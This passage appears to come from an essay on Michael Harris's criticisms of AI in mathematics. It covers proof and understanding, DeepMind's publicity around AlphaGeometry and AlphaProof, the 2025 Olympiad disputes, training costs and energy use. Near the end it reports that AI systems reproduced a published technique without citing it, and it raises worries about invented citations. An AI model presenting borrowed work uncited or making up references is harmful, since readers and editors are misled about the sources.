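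Harris considers the question open. The mathematician Tony Feng, who has worked extensively with leading models, told him that people overestimate the role of deliberate mathematical training and that the models' ability arises mostly from "statistical pattern matching at huge scale". Harris replies in Silicon Reckoner that only someone with subpoena power could find out, because the companies keep their training secret. The use of Lean is easier to trace. The Riemann proof depended on the same kind of automatic checking as AlphaProof, although mathematicians had been developing proof checkers long before DeepMind used them.

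### The argument from understanding

Harris's remaining argument, made in Boston Review, is that mathematicians seek understanding, and that solving a problem need not bring any. This argument doesn't depend on what AI can solve. He cites the geometer William Thurston, who held that what mathematicians accomplish is "to advance human understanding of mathematics". He also reports that nine in ten of his department's grant proposals that year had the word "understand" in the abstract.

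The worry that computer proofs may not help people understand mathematics is older than modern AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computer time to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Few people doubted the result, but the mathematician Frank Bonsall objected that nobody could personally understand an argument partly "hidden away in a box". Harris prefers Yuri Manin's maxim that a good proof "makes us wiser".

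Harris's main example is the Riemann hypothesis. Computers had already tested it so thoroughly that he considered the evidence as good as a proof for any commercial purpose, but mathematicians wanted to know why the primes behave as it predicts. In June 2026 he wrote that many of them dreaded "a million-line proof" that would mark the defeat of human understanding. Five months later they got a proof of 17 million lines. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

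In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration that made a complaint about the hardest problems in mathematics similar to the one Harris had made about school contests in 2024. The declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major open problems but calls problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. As Cornelißen (2026) summarises the reasoning in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, famous problems used to be good milestones because anyone who solved one had usually found a new method. If a machine finds a solution without a usable new idea, solving the problem no longer marks that kind of progress.

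De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. By that definition, the Lean code is not a proof. This position seems less useful than Harris's, because mathematicians can study the code to find out whether it contains an idea, and the definition settles that question in advance. Tao wants the profession to give more credit for digesting results in this way and less for being first.

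Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at DeepMind, expects the objection to look weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, already runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may take "a village of mathematicians", as it did with that proof.

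Harris would presumably answer that a village needs trust and a shared culture. Andrew Blumberg, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, told him that people tend to assume a colleague's proof is in good faith because the colleague has a reputation to lose. A machine has no reputation to lose and can produce wrong proofs endlessly. Lean removes that problem for any theorem stated in it, including the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians still have to read the proof to find an explanation.

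## How DeepMind's results were publicised and paid for

Harris's January 2024 post is as much about how DeepMind announced AlphaGeometry as about the program itself. By then he had seen enough of the company's "breakthroughs" to recognise a routine in which an "obligatory" article in *Nature*, a press release and coverage in the major international press appear simultaneously. In the copy that PicoBlog preserves, he calls this "orchestrated for maximum impact".

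Journalists call this arrangement an embargo. Scientific journals routinely show reporters papers early on condition that they wait to publish their stories. In *AlphaGeometry*, the Lean user Floris van Doorn (2024) described how this embargo ended on 17 January. Van Doorn had received the paper the day before, with a request for comments. MIT Technology Review's story was out by 16:05, but the paper was still missing from *Nature*'s website at 16:10. It was there by 16:19.

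About a day before Harris saw the New York Times article, the writer Margaret Wertheim sent him a few lines of DeepMind's blog post, including the promise, in bold type, to "discover and verify new knowledge". He spent the day imagining dozens of science-fiction scenarios before he read that the subject was Euclidean geometry. DeepMind could defend the phrase, since AlphaGeometry did derive and check theorems that no person had given it. But almost any random geometric figure yields true statements that nobody has written down, and mathematicians wouldn't normally call those new knowledge.

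Harris came close to calling AlphaGeometry a publicity stunt. He wrote that to be "more than another such publicity stunt", it had to look convincingly like a step towards something much bigger, and he saw no reason to think it was one.

The embargo gives reporters time to find sceptics, a benefit Harris doesn't mention. His best source, the historian Michael Barany, came from the same New York Times article. According to the London Institute's *AI at the Olympiad*, three publications asked the institute's scientists for comment, and the scientists were more cautious than the Olympiad's president, who found the results "stunning and breathtaking".

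### The July 2024 announcement

DeepMind followed most of the routine but had no journal article. It published its post on 25 July, three days after the Olympiad ended. Within two hours a Lean user was congratulating the team on The New York Times' *Move Over, Mathematicians, Here Comes AlphaProof* (2024). The reporter, Siobhan Roberts, must have had advance access, because the article already included interviews with DeepMind's researchers and comments from both outside markers.

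Roberts (2024) opened with the ceremonial gong that DeepMind's researchers ring for momentous results. They had rung it for AlphaGo in 2016 and AlphaZero in 2017. This time they moved it into the room where they were watching the system work and rang it after every solved problem. DeepMind supplied the video of the gong that ran with the story. Pushmeet Kohli, the company's vice president of research, called the result a "phase transition". David Silver, who led its work on reinforcement learning, called it "a step-change in the history of mathematics" and hoped that computers would now go from proving "very, very simple things" to proving things that humans can't.

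Silver's remark oversimplifies the history. The computer proof of the four-colour theorem was almost fifty years old by then, although people had planned it and used the machine for the calculations. The remark has held up well as a forecast, since Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis a little over two years later.

The article was more careful than its headline. The subheading suggested that AI might become "a worthy collaborator for humans". Roberts also reported the three-day solving times and quoted Gowers as saying there was "quite a long way to go" before computers could do research-level mathematics.

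Writers gradually dropped the qualifications when they described DeepMind's result as a silver medal. DeepMind had written of a "silver-medal standard", and Scientific American used "Silver-Medal Level" in its headline. In *Google's own mathlete*, Nover wrote that the models "came away with a silver medal performance", but mentioned their unlimited time in the next sentence. Harris more or less said that DeepMind won a silver medal when he summed up the companies' successes as "silver medal in 2024, gold medal in 2025" in his 2026 essay for Boston Review.

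Kevin Buzzard objected to the medal, with a smiley, three minutes after the news reached the Lean forum. Wieser replied for DeepMind that a medallist would probably also have to be human and under 20, and that Google was 25.

### Sixteen months without a paper

Buzzard was more serious about the missing paper. When Lean users asked on the first day how the search worked, Wieser could only refer them to DeepMind's promise of more technical details "soon". Even a specialist like Jason Rute couldn't tell what the program did during the three days, and he wondered whether "AlphaZero" was "just branding". Stanislas Polu, who had tried similar methods, asked whether the name was marketing or described a core part of the system. Silver explained more in a public talk that Lean users were discussing by October, and the AlphaGeometry 2 paper followed in February 2025.

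Van Doorn (2025) started a discussion in *Proof or Bluff* about language models' poor results on another Olympiad. In that discussion, in April 2025, Buzzard complained that there was "still no paper on AlphaProof". Instead there were articles like one in the Financial Times, which he thought did "not bode well from the point of view of an academic".

That article reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper should be published. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) adds that the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The wait for the AlphaProof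 paper lasted nearly sixteen months, much longer than the six in the new policy. Whether the rules contributed to the delay is unknown, and peer review is slow anyway.

When the paper came out in November 2025, the publicity was about as imprecise as Harris would have expected. Nature Asia's press release, *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025), announced a system that "can prove complex mathematical theories", when it should have said "theorems". A news report, *DeepMind's latest*, said that the stage in which AlphaProof trains on variants of a problem hadn't been in AlphaZero, "Or anywhere else". The variants may well have been new, but Rute had pointed out in July 2024 that an earlier paper already used reinforcement learning on single proofs.

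DeepMind was much more open about its results than about its method. It named two respected outside markers, and in its post it disclosed the solving times and the fact that the problems had been translated by hand. It also published AlphaProof's Lean proofs the same day. A Lean user posted a link to them within fifteen minutes of Wieser's message, and about an hour later van Doorn found the pointless induction on the number 12. DeepMind probably would not have given critics this material if it had been interested only in publicity.

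This openness had limits. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not how much computing was used to find it. DeepMind also did not release its Lean versions of problems 3 and 5, which AlphaProof had failed to solve, although Wieser doubted that they would add anything to the versions other people had written. Joseph Myers, one of the two markers, said in the same discussion that AI researchers rarely publish negative results.

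### The dispute over the 2025 scores

The students in Bath didn't know that DeepMind was working on their problems, partly because, according to Roberts, the researchers did not want to steal the spotlight. The companies were less discreet in 2025. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI announced its gold-level score right after the closing ceremony and before the party. DeepMind waited until the following Monday.

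DeepMind and OpenAI gave different accounts of what the organisers had asked for. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that his company had delayed its announcement because the Olympiad's board wanted independent experts to verify the results and the students to get their applause first. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied to critics that an organiser had asked OpenAI only to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so. The accounts may both be true, since Brown also said that OpenAI had not been in formal contact with the Olympiad. A volunteer who helped set and mark the problems wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) about old friends and the Australian team's six medals before discussing the companies, which is the order in which the critics would have liked the news to come out.

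Verification was the bigger issue. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, a mathematics professor called the companies' participation an "unusual sideshow" and reported the Olympiad president's warning that the organisers could not validate the companies' methods or how much computing they had used. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, also found that neither company explained its system in much detail. The proofs were in ordinary prose this time, so Lean could not check them either, which made them harder to verify than the 2024 results.

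### Who can pay for it

In what he calls a digression "(that is not really a digression) on billionaires", Harris argues that people were reading about AlphaGeometry only because some billionaires were willing to pay for a billion random diagrams. If only technology companies can afford such training, their owners decide which mathematical projects get it and so gain influence over the direction of the subject. He mentions the Breakthrough Prize as an earlier sign of that influence, since technology billionaires created it "so that scientists are glamorized".

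Harris's evidence about cost came from a lecture by Amaury Hayat, who trains AI models to search for proofs. Harris asked whether such training would be possible without the technology industry's resources. He learned that Hayat had done the training with a team at Meta, and concluded that a university department "would not have been an option".

According to the AlphaProof paper, training on variants of a problem took an average of 500 chip-days per problem on DeepMind's set of past Olympiad questions. To finish that in two to three days, the company would need around 170 to 250 chips running at once. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, one problem would cost about $24,000, not including AlphaProof's main training. A university could pay for a few such problems but not for hundreds. Silver told Roberts that a team can make such a system faster by giving it more computing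 power. But Luigi Massacci, a Lean expert who advised the AlphaProof team, pointed out that the program isn't much use to a mathematician with a laptop who gets its answer only after retirement.

Harris's argument is weaker for geometry, where programs without a trained language model later matched AlphaGeometry's score. His own 2026 essay also contains counterexamples. One project used a hundred-line machine-learning program produced on a laptop. Another, whose authors include the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska, received Swiss public money.

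The effect of billionaires' money on the choice of research topics is harder to measure, but Harris has since collected some signs of it. In *More thoughts on benchmarks*, from summer 2025, he reports that a few colleagues had helped design benchmarks to the industry's specifications. One wanted to see "how the sausage is made". Another compared AI to a bulldozer and thought it better to sit on top than to stand in its path. Harris calls this attitude "progressive defeatism". In January 2026 the company Handshake AI wrote to his department offering senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train a model to read scientific papers. He described the work in Boston Review as "a textbook case of alienated labor", because the results belong to a client the researchers presumably never learn about.

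### The energy bill

Harris posed the energy question as a word problem, asking for the environmental impact of creating AlphaGeometry's 100 million training examples, expressed in wash cycles in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters. When he asked Hayat about the footprint of his own models, Hayat said that one could compute it and that it was "pretty bad".

AlphaGeometry's paper has enough information for a rough estimate of the electricity used. DeepMind ran 100,000 processors for 72 hours, or 7.2 million processor-hours. If each processor drew 10 watts, they used 72,000 kilowatt-hours, about as much as seven American homes use in a year. That is enough for 72,000 washes at one kilowatt-hour each, slightly less than one per resident of Mountain View. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, and the estimate excludes the training of the language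 model. A similar estimate for AlphaProof, at 300 watts per chip, gives 3,600 kilowatt-hours for each problem that went through training on variants, or about four months of a home's electricity.

These amounts are small for a company of Google's size. Harris cites an estimate that training GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, produced as much carbon dioxide as 938 Americans do in a year, and he calls this negligible compared with Bitcoin. He worried more about the eventual cost of many such systems, which nobody knew. He was also right that the companies volunteer little information about it. DeepMind's July 2024 post gives solving times but no figures for hardware or energy. The Leiden Declaration, a code of ethics for AI and mathematics that Harris helped draft in 2026, includes environmental impact among its concerns.

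### "Calling the industry's bluff"

By 2026 Harris was arguing in Boston Review that AI companies want to solve famous problems because doing so brings prestige, which brings in investment. The prize money can't be the attraction, because the million dollars offered for the Riemann hypothesis is less, he writes, than Google spent on AI every ten minutes in 2025 (which implies more than $50 billion over the year). He also found OpenAI's public relations "even more shrill than usual" as the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

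In the same essay, Harris accuses "serious journals like Science and Nature" of "repeating industry talking points". His example is a *Nature* article in which four authors argued that language models had already reached artificial general intelligence. The general charge seems too broad, because *Nature* also published the AlphaProof paper, which reports the system's computing requirements and its weak results in combinatorics.

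Harris's most combative line on the subject is that mathematicians "are finally calling the industry’s bluff". It comes from his introduction to Tamara Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest essay on Silicon Reckoner from early 2026. Readers could easily mistake the line for Kolda's because it opens the post, but in the same introduction Harris says how pleased he is to publish her piece, and her essay starts further down under her own name. Kolda's website also lists the essay as a guest post.

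Harris considered the use of Olympiad scores and similar tests to support exaggerated predictions a bluff, which First Proof called by setting unpublished research questions. He writes that the press could, for once, cover a story about AI and mathematics that the industry had not sponsored. He liked the coverage more than usual, but not all of the headlines. One New York Times article was published as "These Mathematicians Are Putting A.I. to the Test" but also appeared in searches as "These Mathematicians Are Trying to Educate A.I.", which he blamed on "some incorrigible editor". He also objected that OpenAI's staff had sometimes suggested that its model retry promising strategies, because First Proof's rules forbid human mathematical input.

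Kolda, who contributed one of the ten questions, is less combative. In the First Proof team's own tests, two commercially available systems solved two of the ten, including hers. Both used a published technique that wasn't in her solution, and neither cited it. She suspected a common source only because the two answers were so alike, and had to track it down herself. She worries about plagiarism, invented citations and extra work for journal editors, but she has no doubt that AI will permanently change mathematical research.
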